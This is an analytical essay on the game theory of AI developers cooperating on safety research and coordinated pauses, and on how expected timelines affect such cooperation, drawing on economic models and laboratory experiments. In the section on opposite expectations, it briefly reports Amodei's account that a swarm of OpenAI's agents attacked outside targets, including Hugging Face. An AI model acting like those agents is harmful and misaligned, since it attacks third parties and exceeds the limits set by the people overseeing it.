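# When longer expected timelines lead AI developers to cooperate on safety research

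## What rivals could share, and why the expected timeline might matter

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models and compete for customers, staff and computing power. They also do safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse, and includes testing for dangerous behaviour. A method that makes one company's model safer will often work on a competitor's model too, so all the developers could gain by sharing this research. But because they are racing each other, each has reasons to keep its staff working on its own products and not to share what it knows.

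In an early paper on the problem, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, argued that competition could lead AI companies to spend less on safety than the companies themselves would like. Each company would prefer that they all take care, but fears being the only one that does. How strong that fear is may depend on how long the developers expect the race to last.

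### Five forms of cooperation

Rivals can cooperate on safety in several ways, some of which require giving up much more than others. They give up the least by publishing a method or finding that anyone can use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts this among the reasons for founding the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top" in which other companies adopt safety techniques that one company has published. The publisher benefits too. Amodei reports that many recruits chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and that competitors took more interest in the practice after losing a few candidates over it, though he is describing his own company. Publishing still has a drawback, because research ideas, data and code can be hard to separate from product plans, as Askell and colleagues point out.

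Rivals could also exchange warnings about threats. A developer might tell the others that a model has misbehaved or that attackers have found a way around its safeguards, which often means admitting a weakness of its own. Felstead's legal study, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), includes near-misses among these warnings, since other companies can learn from an accident that almost happened. One channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members at the time of the study were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, though Felstead found very few public details of how it works.

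Developers can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot. An outside tester may catch faults that the owner's staff have stopped noticing, but the owner has to let a competitor probe its product and learn from it. Joint research requires more, because it diverts staff, computing power and ideas from the next product to a common project, such as building models specially for safety evaluation. In 2019 Askell and colleagues judged this sort of active collaboration "fairly limited in quantity, scale, and scope".

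The form of cooperation that puts the most at risk is coordinated delay, an agreement among rivals to postpone training or releasing a model. Each developer risks its revenue and its place in the race. In June 2026, Anthropic conceded that a company that paused alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted any such scheme to ensure that no bad actor could use the slowdown to jump ahead in secret. Delay therefore depends on a way to verify compliance, unlike publishing a paper, which rivals can see for themselves.

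This order is rough. A company could lose more by sharing a warning that exposes a serious flaw in a flagship model than by joining a modest joint project. But delay asks far more of a company than any other step, and antitrust law adds to the difference, since an agreement among competitors to hold back a product looks much more like a cartel than a shared test does. An agreement to delay limits competition itself, whereas companies that share safety research can still build as fast as they like. Much of the public argument in 2026 was about delay, so not all of it is evidence about sharing.

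### Who gets the benefit of safety research

A developer that makes its model harder to misuse also protects people who pay it nothing. Economists call this kind of benefit a positive externality, and they expect companies to produce too little of it. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which in 2018 recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault that could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners.

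Carmakers nonetheless spend heavily on brakes, because regulators, courts and customers penalize failures. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are weaker for AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is. Some of the harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to attribute to one company. And a large enough disaster would cause more damage than the company could pay for, which gives it little financial reason to care how far the damage exceeds that amount.

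Safety research also benefits competitors. The spillover is the fraction of one company's research that helps its rivals without payment. If the spillover is 0.3, $10 million of research at one company is worth as much to a rival as $3 million of the rival's own. A company that can rely on its competitors' findings has less need to do its own research, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes a systematic shortfall in safety investment to this kind of free-riding, even where everyone recognises the common benefit. A high spillover in safety is still good for the public, because the same research then protects the users of several models.

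### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two developers, A and B, each hold a useful safety finding. If one shares its finding, the giver loses 2 units, in staff time and reduced lead, and the receiver gains 5. Each decides whether to share without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for the dilemma.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A loses 2, B gets 5 |
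| **A withholds** | A gets 5, B loses 2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B shares, A gets 3 by sharing and 5 by withholding. If B withholds, A loses 2 by sharing and gets 0 by withholding. So A does better by withholding either way. B can reason the same way, so both withhold and get 0, when they could have had 3 each by sharing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) applied the term to slowing down AI development, where everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down, but a lab that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals.

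AI developers may not face the payoffs in this table. Suppose that sharing A's finding with B makes an accident at B less likely, and that such an accident would lead to regulation and public distrust of the whole industry. If this lower risk is worth 3 to A, sharing leaves A better off by 1 whatever B does, and the dilemma disappears. If it is worth only 1, the dilemma remains. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at any intellectual task, is in nobody's self-interest, because the dangers are greater and the rewards of winning less certain than supporters of racing suppose. Their argument is mainly about states. Applied to companies, it would mean that some developers are misjudging their own payoffs.

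Askell and colleagues write the choice in a general form. Let *p* be the probability that A gives to B's cooperating. Call A's payoff *a* when both cooperate, *b* when A cooperates alone, *c* when A takes advantage of a cooperating B, and *d* when neither cooperates. It is rational for A to cooperate if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Each of the five factors corresponds to one term. High trust means a high *p*, and shared upside means a high *a*. Low exposure means *b* is not too painful, low advantage means *c* is not too tempting, and shared downside means *d* is bad for everybody.

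With the numbers in the table, the left side is 5*p* − 2 and the right side is 5*p*. Sharing falls short by 2 at every value of *p*, so A would withhold even if it were certain that B would share. If customers or research partners punish a company that takes without giving, and *c* falls from 5 to 2, the right side becomes 2*p* and sharing is better for A once *p* is above two-thirds. Trust can change A's decision only in the second case, which is a reason to be wary of proposals that rely on trust-building alone.

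Askell and her co-authors use "cooperating" to mean keeping up an acceptable level of care in development, in the expectation that others will do the same. Companies can work towards this by sharing research, correcting false beliefs about rivals, opening development to outside scrutiny and rewarding high standards. Askell and her co-authors see joint work as useful partly for its results and partly because it lets each company see what the others are working on. They acknowledge that the table leaves out degrees of care, unintentional neglect of safety and uncertainty about whether a rival has kept its word. But real companies interact repeatedly, which generally makes cooperation easier, so a single-round table is probably too pessimistic.

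### The finish and the prize

A developer's expected timeline is how long it thinks it will take before someone reaches the capability that would decide the race. This estimate may be wrong, and two rivals can have quite different estimates.

The hazard rate expresses the same belief as a probability: the chance that the race ends in the next period, given that it has not ended yet. A developer that puts this at 10 percent a year, every year, expects to wait ten years on average and sees a 73 percent chance that the race will still be on after three. At 50 percent a year the average wait is two years, and the chance of the race lasting beyond three is about 13 percent. A longer expected timeline means a lower hazard rate. (Some economists of AI use "hazard" for the chance of a disaster, which is a separate quantity.)

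The final prize is what the winner gains by finishing first, separate from the income developers earn along the way. A race is winner-take-all if the first to finish gets all or nearly all of that prize. Askell and colleagues assume a milder "winner takes more" race, in which second place is worth less than first and third less than second. They grant that even this may not hold, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and often do better than pioneers. They also doubt that the race must have a finish. AI development could be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which case the idea of a near or distant finish would mean much less.

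*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates how much competition for the prize contributes to the hurry. In its calibration, three racing developers get through the takeoff period, the phase of very rapid AI advance, in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. They move faster because each wants the prize and each ignores part of the risk that its speed imposes on everyone else. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than nine-tenths of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordination. This result depends on the assumption that racing developers put half their computing power into research, which the calibration uses to set the strength of the contest.

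### Two opposite expectations

Developers may be more likely to share safety research if they expect a longer timeline. A developer that expects to deal with the same rivals for many years has more to lose if they catch it using their research without sharing its own. The final prize is also further off, so it should weigh less in today's decisions. Askell and colleagues make a related point in a footnote, where they say that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once and so weaken the incentive to cooperate. But the speed of progress is different from the time remaining, since a slow race can be nearly over. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* links the two by arguing that longer timelines probably bring a slower takeoff, which would give institutions more warning. Secrecy may matter as well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*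 (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy and makes cooperation on essential safety research much harder, though it is mainly concerned with a race between the United States and China.

The rival claim is that a near finish makes sharing more likely, because it frightens people. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) fits this claim. Amodei wants developers to slow down together for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as AI systems took on more of the work of building their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face. He says slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but researchers can learn a lot from current models. If he is right, safety findings become more valuable as the finish approaches,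 and rivals have more worth sharing. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed, three days after the essay appeared, that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, so that work began before the essay.

The finish drew nearer and the danger became more visible in the same months, so these events do not separate the effects of the two. A formal model can help separate them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that each choose how fast to develop while safety advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. At low risk, racing is stable, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone, but lasting joint restraint from an even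 start is not stable. At intermediate risk, either pattern can be stable. At high risk, only restraint is stable. Danger therefore favours restraint, much as in the rival claim. But restraint also becomes easier to sustain when firms put more weight on future profits, which is close to the reasoning behind the original claim. The model has no finish line and is about pace rather than sharing, so it settles neither claim.

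Both effects could well operate at once. A developer that revises its timeline from three years to fifteen expects to deal with its rivals for longer, and is also less alarmed. Which effect is stronger will depend on whether rivals can see and respond to each other's conduct, how large the final prize is, how many companies are chasing it, and who is ahead and by how much. It will also depend on how much one company's safety findings benefit the others, and on what competitors can legally do together.

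## Repeated dealing: how the expected end of the race changes the value of keeping a bargain

Two developers that trade safety findings every few months face a different choice from the pair in the single-round table. A developer that takes a rival's finding and gives nothing in return gains once but loses later exchanges, and a longer expected timeline means more exchanges to lose. Game theorists call this effect of later rounds on present behavior the shadow of the future.

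### The condition for continued sharing

Let *T* be a developer's payoff when it withholds and the other shares, *R* its payoff when both share, and *P* its payoff when neither does. In a prisoner's dilemma, *T* > *R* > *P*. After each round, the two deal with each other again with probability δ (delta), the continuation probability. Suppose both follow the "grim" strategy, the harshest kind of conditional cooperation, in which each shares until the other withholds once and then never shares again.

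A developer that keeps sharing gets *R* now, δ*R* on average from the next round, δ²*R* from the one after, and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ). A developer that withholds gets *T* now and *P* in every later round, or *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Sharing pays at least as well if

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory work, gives the same threshold in slightly different notation. With the payoffs in the earlier table (*T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 0), the threshold is 0.4. If each company thought another exchange was at least 40 percent likely, the two could sustain sharing that would make no sense in a single round.

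If the exchanges can stop only when the race ends, δ is 1 − *h*, where *h* is the hazard rate per round. In an invented example with a stronger temptation, *T* = 9, *R* = 5, *P* = 3, and the developers exchange once a quarter. The threshold is 4/6, so sharing can last if *h* is at most 1/3 per quarter, which gives an expected timeline of at least nine months. At *h* = 1/4, the developers expect the race to last a year. Sharing throughout is then worth 20, and withholding now is worth 9 + 9 = 18. At *h* = 1/2, they expect it to last six months. Sharing is then worth 10 and withholding 12, so the bargain fails.

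### Adding the final prize

So far the end of the race has only cut off future exchanges. It also hands somebody the final prize, *V*. Suppose that withholding once raises a developer's chance of winning by *q* if the race ends that same quarter. Withholding now gains 4 (the difference between *T* and *R*) plus *hqV*. It loses 2 (the difference between *R* and *P*) in each later quarter, and the developer expects (1 − *h*)/*h* of those. Sharing therefore lasts only if

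2(1 − *h*)/*h* ≥ 4 + *hqV*.

A longer timeline favors cooperation on both sides of this inequality. It adds future exchanges that a developer would lose by cheating, and it makes the race less likely to end in the one quarter when the head start matters.

That last assumption favors sharing, however, because a head start might last until the race ends, whenever that is. The developer then gains *q* for certain rather than with probability *h*, and the right-hand side becomes 4 + *qV*. The table gives the largest *qV* at which sharing can be sustained in each case.

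| Expected timeline | *h* per quarter | Limit on *qV* if the head start lasts one quarter | Limit on *qV* if it lasts to the finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 year | 1/4 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 years | 1/8 | 80 | 10 |
| 3 years | 1/12 | 216 | 18 |

Suppose the prize is worth 1,000, which is 200 times the value of one quarter of mutual sharing. If the race is expected to last a year, the bargain is worth keeping only if a head start lasting one quarter adds no more than 0.8 percentage points to the chance of winning. If the race is expected to last three years, the limit is 21.6 points. For a head start that lasts to the finish, the limits are 0.2 points at one year and 1.8 at three. A longer timeline therefore raises the limit considerably in both cases, but perhaps not enough to sustain cooperation when the prize is large and the lead lasts.

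Much then depends on *q*, which should differ between sharing and coordinated delay. A developer that withholds a method for detecting deception in its models probably gains little ground in the race, unless the method also makes the models more useful, but a developer that secretly keeps training while its rivals pause could gain a lot. The same three-year timeline might therefore be long enough to sustain an exchange of safety findings but far too short to sustain a pause.

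### Exchanging more often

The condition depends on the chance that the race ends before the other side can respond, not on the number of years left. Developers can lower that chance by dealing more often. Suppose they trade monthly instead of quarterly, with each payoff a third as large. The threshold for *h* is still 1/3, but it now applies per month, so without a prize, sharing can survive an expected timeline as short as three months instead of nine. With an expected year to go, the limit on *qV* for a head start lasting one round rises from 8 to 72.

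With these numbers, the expected timeline has to be at least three times the interval between exchanges. That interval represents the time a developer needs to notice that its rival has cheated and respond. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) makes this explicit in a model of agreements between states. In the model, whether an agreement is enforceable depends on the discount rate (how much less the parties value later payoffs) multiplied by the delay in detecting a violation, so halving the delay has the same effect as halving the discount rate.

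Cooperation is harder to sustain on safety research where a breach is hard to detect. A company knows at once when a rival refuses it access to a model for testing, but it may take a year to learn that the rival found a flaw and kept quiet. In that case, monthly meetings achieve very little. With a one-year lag, cooperation in the example above would need an expected timeline of three years even with no prize at stake.

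Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested how response time affects cooperation in 60-second laboratory games. When players could change their choice at any moment, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 percent in most cases. In games divided into eight subperiods, the rate was less than half as high, and in one-shot games it approached zero. In follow-up sessions, cooperation rose almost in a straight line as the subperiods got shorter. Because the length of the game stayed the same, the increase came from quicker responses.

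### When everyone knows the last round

The argument so far assumes there is always some chance of another exchange. Suppose instead that both developers know the race will end after exactly twelve quarters. In the twelfth, neither has any future sharing to lose, so both withhold. Both can foresee this in the eleventh, so they know that sharing then won't lead to sharing later, and they withhold in the eleventh too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter, so they never share. By this logic, called backward induction, a known end twenty years away rules out sharing just as much as one next year.

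No developer knows the date that exactly. This matters because *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. Common knowledge means that both players know the number, both know that the other knows it, and so on.

The hazard rate need not be constant. Suppose both developers in the worked example put it at 1/12 a quarter for the next two years and know that it will then jump to 60 percent and stay there. The bargain could not hold after the jump, so the last quarter before it would act as the last round. Strict backward induction would then unravel the sharing from that quarter back to the start, even though the end of the race looked far off at first. A developer that expects AI research to speed up sharply on a known schedule is in roughly this position. If it is unsure when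 the speed-up will come, there is no known last round from which the unravelling can start.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) offered another solution in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. They dropped the assumption that each player is sure of the other's options, motives and behaviour. Suppose A thinks there is a small chance that B is committed to sharing for as long as A does. A purely self-interested B then has a reason to share too, because the first time it withholds, A will learn that it is self-interested and stop sharing. A also has a reason to share, since it benefits for as long as B keeps sharing. Both can therefore share for most of the game and withhold only near the end. Andreoni and Miller (1993) tested this model directly in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma: Experimental Evidence* and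 found that it predicted behaviour well.

For AI developers, this means a reputation for caring about safety could keep an exchange going even when they can see the end of the race coming, and even if the reputation is partly an act. It also suggests the exchange would be weakest shortly before the end.

### What people do in the laboratory

Researchers can vary the expected length of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in the laboratory, which they can't do with the AI race. In Dal Bó (2005), *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played the game for money through computers. In half the sessions, a four-sided die rolled after each round decided whether the pair continued, and the chance of another round was zero, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other sessions, the games had a fixed, announced length of one, two or four rounds, which matched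 the average length of the dice games. Any difference between the two kinds of session would therefore come from the open end, not the number of rounds.

Excluding the first three games, when the players were still learning, the students cooperated 9 percent of the time with no chance of another round, 27 percent with a chance of 1/2 and 37 percent with a chance of 3/4. In the fourth round, 35 percent cooperated in the dice games and 11 percent in the fixed games, where that round was the last. The 11 percent is about the rate in one-shot play. The fixed games had less cooperation even in the first round (35 percent, against 46 percent in the dice games), so the players seem to have looked ahead.

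Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs whose thresholds, by the formula above, are about 0.54 and 0.45. With a continuation chance of 1/2, which falls between them, both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds under the first set and 19 percent under the second. The difference is in the direction the formula predicts, but mutual cooperation was uncommon even under the second set.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, gave people far more practice. Their 266 students at New York University each played between 23 and 77 repeated games, under one of six combinations of continuation chance and reward for mutual cooperation. The other payoffs stayed the same. These were the cooperation rates over all rounds:

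| Chance of another round | Low reward (threshold 0.72) | Middle reward (threshold 0.40) | High reward (threshold 0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10% | 18% | 35% |
| 3/4 | 20% | 59% | 76% |

Only the top left cell fails the condition, and cooperation there dwindled as the students gained experience. But cooperation was little higher in two of the five cells that meet it. With the middle reward and a chance of 1/2, for example, the students could have sustained cooperation but mostly didn't. A longer expected game raised cooperation a lot with the middle and high rewards, but much less with the low reward.

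Fear of being the only one to cooperate is the explanation that fits best. The threshold formula assumes that both players start out sharing, so it leaves out the payoff for sharing while the other withholds. A real player has to guess what the other will do. With the middle reward and a continuation chance of 1/2, cooperation is worthwhile only for a player who is at least 72 percent confident that the other is a conditional cooperator. When the continuation chance rises to 3/4, the confidence needed falls to 27 percent.

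The same calculation applies to the invented developers. Suppose a developer that shares alone gets 0. With an expected year to go, A should start sharing only if it thinks B is at least 60 percent likely to be a conditional cooperator. With three years to go, about 14 percent is enough. Trust made no difference in the single-round table, but in repeated dealing it can determine whether developers share, and they need less of it when the timeline is longer.

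In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the choices of 2,415 people in 15 studies. By the seventh game, 49 percent cooperated in the first round when the threshold condition held, compared with 14 percent when it failed. For one set of payoffs, they estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 0.1 to 0.9 lifts first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 percent in people's first game, but from 20 to 81 percent in their fifteenth. AI developers deal with each other often enough to learn who keeps a bargain, but they will go through this race only once and can't learn from earlier races how such bargains end. The smaller first-game effect may therefore be the better guide to how they will behave.

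Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared several ways of running such games in the laboratory. At the same discount rate, players defected more, and used the grim strategy less, when they expected more rounds. Expecting a longer interaction is therefore not interchangeable in practice with putting a high weight on the future, though the formula includes only the weight on the future.

People cooperate more in games with a known end than backward induction implies. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) reanalysed five earlier experiments and reported a new one, in which students played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation easy or difficult. In the easy eight-round games, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90 percent. Players learned to cooperate conditionally up to some round and then defect.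 With experience they defected earlier, but only by about one round for every ten games. When Embrey and colleagues simulated 1,000 games from their estimates of how each player learned, cooperation in the easy eight-round games was still declining but had not disappeared.

They also tested why longer games bring more cooperation. A common explanation is that people find it hard to reason back through many rounds. They chose payoffs so that cooperating in the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game required the same confidence in the other player, though the eight-round game took twice as many steps of reasoning. First-round cooperation was about the same in both, mostly between 40 and 60 percent. The extra rounds seem to have mattered because they made cooperation worth more, and the timeline argument depends on this effect.

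These players all chose between two buttons for small sums of money. They immediately saw what the other player had done, and there was no final prize for whoever was ahead. The experiments are good evidence for the mechanism, but they provide little evidence about how large *V* and *q* can get before it stops working.

### Easier to enforce, harder to agree

In these experiments, the experimenter fixed what "cooperate" meant. Companies have to agree on what their cooperation will consist of before they can keep or break it, and Fearon's main argument is that a long future makes this agreement harder to reach. A party that expects an agreement to last gains more from good terms, so it holds out for them. Fearon was writing about treaties on arms and trade, but the same logic applies to companies.

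In Fearon's model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt. Each prefers a different one, and both prefer either deal to none. Each waits for the other to give in, and while they wait both bear the cost of having no agreement. Once one concedes, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen terms. If the better deal is worth *x* a year to one side and the worse deal *y*, then winning the standoff is worth (*x* − *y*)/*r*, where *r* is the discount rate. As *r* falls, the value of winning grows without limit, and giving in today becomes hardly better than giving in tomorrow. Both sides dig in. The expected delay is

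(*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]),

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what each side loses per year without an agreement.

Fearon works out a case in which the better deal is worth 1 a year, the worse deal is worth 0, and each side loses 5 a year until they agree. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the two sides agree within a year about 63 percent of the time, and the average delay is one year. At 5 percent, the average delay would be two years. The same pattern holds when neither side knows how much the other loses by waiting. It also holds when the benefits of cooperating will end at a fixed date, with the two sides agreeing sooner if that date is nearer.

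For the AI race, that last result implies the opposite of the usual claim, since developers who thought the finish was near would stop haggling sooner. Suppose developers discount the future only because the race may end, so that *r* is the hazard rate per year. In Fearon's example, the average delay is then a tenth of the expected timeline, which is about five weeks if the developers expect one year and a year if they expect ten. The chance that the race ends before they agree is about one in eleven in both cases. A longer timeline therefore postpones the agreement without making it less likely. The delay could still do harm, because developers release models in the meantime.

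The result also depends on the parties having only two possible deals to choose from. In standard bargaining models, parties who can split the difference and know each other's costs agree at once, whatever the discount rate. When they are unsure of each other's costs, theory allows both quick agreement and long standoffs. Fearon grants this and claims only that a long future will sometimes produce a costly standoff where the simpler theory predicts cooperation.

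He cites some evidence that bargaining is often the larger obstacle. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne's study of the 1978 Bonn economic summit found little sign that fear of broken promises had hampered the talks. But he points out that governments seldom negotiate seriously over agreements they could not enforce, so the record of negotiations will make enforcement look easier than it is. The same bias would affect any list of deals between AI developers.

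### Which kinds of sharing need a hard bargain

Fearon's objection applies much more to some of the five forms of cooperation than to others. Publishing a safety method requires no bargain, because the developer chooses what to release and when, and no rival has to accept its terms. Companies can publish expecting others to do the same, and a longer timeline can strengthen that expectation without creating a contract to negotiate.

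Companies that share warnings about attacks and misbehaving models need to agree on some rules, mainly on what to report and who may see it. They have little reason to fight over these rules, and every week without them leaves all the companies exposed to attacks that one has already seen. In Fearon's formula, this means the gap between the deals is small and the loss from waiting is large. If the gap in his example shrinks from 1 to 0.1 and everything else stays the same, the average delay drops from a year to about a month.

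Testing each other's models raises more points of dispute, such as which models to include, how much access to give and who may publish the results. But an even swap is an obvious compromise, and Fearon notes that an obvious solution can speed agreement. Joint research is harder to agree on because the partners must settle who pays, whose staff and computing power the project uses, and who owns the results. A company that expects those terms to last ten years has good reason to hold out for better ones.

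Developers would bargain hardest over a coordinated delay, because almost every term affects who wins. A pause may freeze one company's lead if it starts this month and another's if it starts after the next release. A limit on computing power hurts whichever company has the most. In Fearon's model, lopsided agreements are also harder to enforce, because the side with the worse terms is more tempted to break them, so a company that wins the argument over terms may end up with a pause that doesn't hold. A quick deal is most likely in his framework when going without one would be very harmful, as it would be for developers who believed that racing on would soon cause a disaster.

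## A model in which a distant finish favours safe conduct

In the repeated games above, developers keep a bargain because they foresee losing a partner if they break it. A distant finish can also favour safety when no developer looks ahead. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between companies that follow safety precautions and companies that skip them, and varies the length of the race. When the finish is near, the companies that skip precautions take over unless disaster is very likely. When it is far away, the safe companies prevail across a wider range of risks. This effect appears only under fairly demanding conditions.

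### The rules of the race

Two companies race over *W* rounds of development. In each round they share a market income *b*, and the first to finish also wins a prize, *B*. A company that plays "safe" pays a cost *c* each round and moves at speed 1. A company that plays "unsafe" avoids this cost and moves at a higher speed *s*, so it finishes in *W*/*s* rounds. If both finish together, they split the prize.

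In each round of unsafe development, a company has a chance *p_fo* of being found out and earning nothing that round. A company that is unsafe throughout also has a chance *p_r* of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has earned, including the prize. A company that is unsafe half the time has half that chance of disaster.

The companies divide the market in proportion to their speed. This gives A the following income per round, before any disaster or prize:

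| | B safe | B unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A safe** | *b*/2 − *c* | (1 − *p_fo*) × *b*/(*s* + 1) + *p_fo* × *b* − *c* |
| **A unsafe** | (1 − *p_fo*) × *sb*/(*s* + 1) | (1 − *p_fo*²) × *b*/2 |

Two safe companies split the market, and each pays for its precautions. When a safe company faces an unsafe one, the unsafe company gets the larger share unless it is caught, in which case the safe company takes the whole market for that round. Two unsafe companies split the market if neither is caught. If only one is caught, the other takes the whole market, and if both are caught, both earn nothing.

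The preprint mostly uses *c* = 1, *b* = 4, *s* = 1.5 and *B* = 10,000. With a detection chance of 0.1, a safe company earns 1 per round against a safe rival and 0.84 against an unsafe one. An unsafe company earns 2.16 against a safe rival and 1.98 against an unsafe one, so two unsafe companies earn almost twice as much per round as two safe ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate, but here only the risk of disaster can leave two unsafe companies worse off than two safe ones.

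The model spreads the prize over the rounds it took to win. If both companies are safe, each adds *B*/2*W* to its average income. If an unsafe company beats a safe one, the safe company adds nothing and the unsafe one adds *sB*/*W*, because it collects the whole prize in fewer rounds. If both are unsafe, each adds *sB*/2*W*. The model then multiplies all of an always-unsafe company's income by 1 − *p_r*, its chance of avoiding disaster.

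### Copying the successful

Each company follows one of three strategies. A company playing "always safe" or "always unsafe" ignores what its rival does. A company playing "conditionally safe" starts with a safe round and then copies its rival's previous move. This strategy is more forgiving than the grim strategy.

The companies belong to a population, usually of 100, and meet in random pairs. None of them works out its best strategy. From time to time a company compares its average payoff with another's and decides whether to copy it. The chance that it does is

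1 / (1 + *e*^(−β × *d*)),

where *d* is how much more the other company earns and β is the strength of imitation. With β at 0.1, a company copies one that earns 10 more per round 73 percent of the time. Companies also occasionally try a strategy at random. Han and colleagues then calculate how much of the time the population spends in each strategy over the long run.

A simpler way to tell which strategy the model favours is to check which one is risk-dominant. A strategy is risk-dominant over another if it earns more against an opponent equally likely to use either. In a large population, a risk-dominant strategy displaces the other more easily than the other displaces it.

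### When the finish is near

In what the preprint calls the early regime, *B*/*W* is far larger than *b*, so the prize swamps the income earned along the way. Payoffs can then be measured in units of *B*/*W*. An always-safe company gets 1/2 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An always-unsafe company gets *s* against a safe rival and *s*/2 against an unsafe one, in both cases multiplied by 1 − *p_r*. Against an opponent equally likely to be either, safety does better if 1/2 > (1 − *p_r*) × 3*s*/2, or

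*p_r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

A separate condition determines whether the companies would be better off if all of them were safe: 1/2 > (1 − *p_r*) × *s*/2, or *p_r* > 1 − 1/*s*.

For *s* = 1.5, the two boundaries are 0.78 and 0.33. Above 0.78, safe conduct spreads without help. Below 0.33, unsafe conduct spreads and also gives the companies a higher average payoff. Between the two, unsafe conduct spreads even though the companies would all do better if they were all safe.

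With *p_r* = 0.6 and a race of 100 rounds, two safe companies average about 51 each per round, and two unsafe ones about 31. But an unsafe company racing a safe one averages 61, and the safe company gets less than 1. The race as a whole is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and if companies imitate those that earn more, they all end up unsafe and average about 31.

Conditional players don't change this outcome. A conditionally safe company falls half a step behind an unsafe rival in the first round and then matches its speed, so it never catches up and loses the prize. Conditional safety needs the same disaster risk of 0.78 to prevail. The rival's head start lasts to the finish, an extreme case of the lasting lead that also made sharing fragile in the repeated game. Monitoring doesn't change the outcome either, because a company that is caught loses one round's income but keeps its place in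 the race.

The lower boundary depends on averaging payoffs per round, which is a debatable choice. It makes a prize won in two-thirds of the time count as one and a half times as large, as though the winner could start another such race at once. If companies cared about the total prize instead, universal safety would be better for them at any disaster risk above zero, so the short race would have no region in which everyone gains by skipping precautions. The upper boundary would be two-thirds.

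### When the finish is far away

In the late regime, *B*/*W* is far smaller than *b*. The companies now compete mainly for income, and an unsafe company stands to lose all the income from a very long race. With *p_r* = 0.6 and *p_fo* = 0.1, always-safe is risk-dominant over always-unsafe if

*B*/2*W* + 1 + 0.84 > 0.4 × (4.5*B*/2*W* + 2.16 + 1.98).

This simplifies to *B*/*W* < 0.46, which means the race must last more than about 21,700 rounds. The table gives each strategy's average payoff per round against an opponent equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

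| Rounds (*W*) | *B*/*W* | Always safe | Always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 25.9 | 45.8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.28 |
| 21,700 | 0.46 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Safe conduct has a much smaller advantage in the long race than unsafe conduct has in the short one. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, reports the effect on a population that imitates only weakly. At a disaster risk of 0.75, the population spent 81 percent of its time in the always-unsafe strategy when the race lasted 100 rounds, and 13 or 20 percent, depending on the level of monitoring, when it lasted a million.

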